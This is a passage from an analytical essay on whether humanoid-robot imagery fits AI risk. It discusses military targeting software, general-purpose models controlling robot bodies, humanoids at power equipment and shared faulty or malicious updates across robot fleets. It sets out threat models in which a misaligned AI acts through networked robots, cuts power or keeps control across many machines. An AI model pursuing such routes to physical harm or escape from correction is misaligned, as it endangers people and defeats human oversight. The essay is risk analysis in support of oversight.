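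Targeting software fits the robot picture less well because it has no body. A drawing of a robot soldier would leave out both the database the software searches and the officers who receive its suggestions. Besides Lavender, which ranks possible militants, Israel has a system called Gospel. It launched Gospel in early 2021 to search its digitised information and suggest targets, according to an Associated Press article carried by WTOP. Neither system fires a weapon, and if officers check the suggestions, as the Israeli military says they do, neither is an autonomous weapon. But if the officers had only a few seconds for each name and approved nearly all of them, the software would strongly influence who died.

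General Paul Selva's "Terminator conundrum", about machines that kill without human control, applies to some of these weapons but not others. He worried that such machines would act before people had agreed on the law, and he compared them to a Terminator because they would have "no conscience", not because of how they looked. A flying drone that selected and attacked its own targets would raise this problem in full, while a humanoid soldier under a human operator's control would not, even though it would look much more like the film.

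### Why robots could make the picture more accurate

The best argument for the robot picture is that AI models are starting to control machines. According to Hindustan Times, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI didn't design for the physical world, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when someone connected it to a robot arm. A painting arm poses little threat, but if general-purpose models can learn to use bodies this easily, a misaligned AI could act through any suitable robot that was already online, without having to persuade a person to act for it.

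Some humanoids are also near important equipment. At a Beijing conference in August 2026, a robot called Tien Kung 3.0 checked a bank of high-voltage cabinets for faults. Its makers connect it to a language model from State Grid, the company that runs most of China's electricity network. Their representative told Tao and Zhang that such robots were already at work in several provinces. These robots could weaken the objection that an AI would still need people to keep the power on. The objection remains strong for now, because finding a fault is much easier than replacing a transformer, and the claim that the robots are already at work comes from their maker. Another humanoid at the conference shut a gas valve, cut the power and aimed a fire extinguisher without remote control. A robot with these abilities could also cut the power when nobody wants it to.

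Robots of the same model could share a fault as well as a skill. Unitree's founder told Global Times the company had made between 10,000 and 20,000 of its G1 humanoids. If they all accepted the same faulty or malicious update, thousands could misbehave on the same day, much as in the scenario Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues describe. In July 2026 the US government banned imports of new Chinese humanoids, citing threats of disruption and cyberattacks. The ban shows that officials take the possibility seriously, or at least find it a useful argument, since they also wanted to protect the American AI industry.

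### Why the main danger would still be software

Ten thousand small robots spread across laboratories, schools and theme parks would be ineffective as an army, because many would be switched off or out of battery and people could push the others over. An AI that could break into so many machines at once could probably do more damage by attacking a bank or a power company directly. For a physical attack, it could use cars and industrial robots, which are heavier and far more numerous. The spread of robots in general therefore makes physical harm by AI more likely, but gives little support to the idea that humanoids would cause it.

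If a networked model gave the orders, the decisions would also be made on computers that a photograph of the robot doesn't show. Destroying one robot would not stop the model from controlling others, so engineers would have to correct the model, cut the connection or shut down those computers. A picture of a single metal figure encourages people to look for the danger inside that figure. The picture fits better when each robot runs its own model and nobody can update it remotely, because stopping the robot would then stop that copy of the software. But a fault in the original model could still be present in every other robot that has a copy.

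This argument depends on robots staying scarce and clumsy, but prices are falling quickly. Hindustan Times reports that the average cost of a Unitree humanoid fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded a robotics laboratory called Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. He has an interest in being optimistic, but if he were right, the physical side of the danger would matter much more.

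### Figures that would shift the balance

Shipment forecasts are a poor guide because forecasters keep changing them. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 humanoid shipments from 14,000 to 28,000 and then to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). IDC's forecast for worldwide shipments in 2030 rose from 510,000 in April, in IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), to more than 750,000 by the autumn. If 31 per cent of those went to practical jobs, the same share as in the first half of 2026, that would be about 230,000 robots in a year, compared with the more than 600,000 industrial robots that factories installed in 2025.

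The number of humanoids doing paid work without a remote operator would be a more useful measure than the number shipped. Shanghai aims to have 8,000 humanoids on its production lines by 2028, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. If the city reached that target and the robots ran for months with little help, the picture of AI with a humanoid body would fit ordinary work much better than it does now. Reaching the target would be little evidence of a better fit if most of the robots were still collecting data.

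To judge the danger, people would also need to know how many robots a single model or update could reach, and whether owners could disconnect them. A hundred thousand robots that took orders from one service would be more worrying than a million that ran separately. To judge whether AI could sustain itself, people would need to know how many jobs in power stations, mines and chip factories robots can do without humans. To judge the danger in war, they would need to know how many humanoids armies had armed, compared with drones, and how often officers rejected the targets that software suggested.
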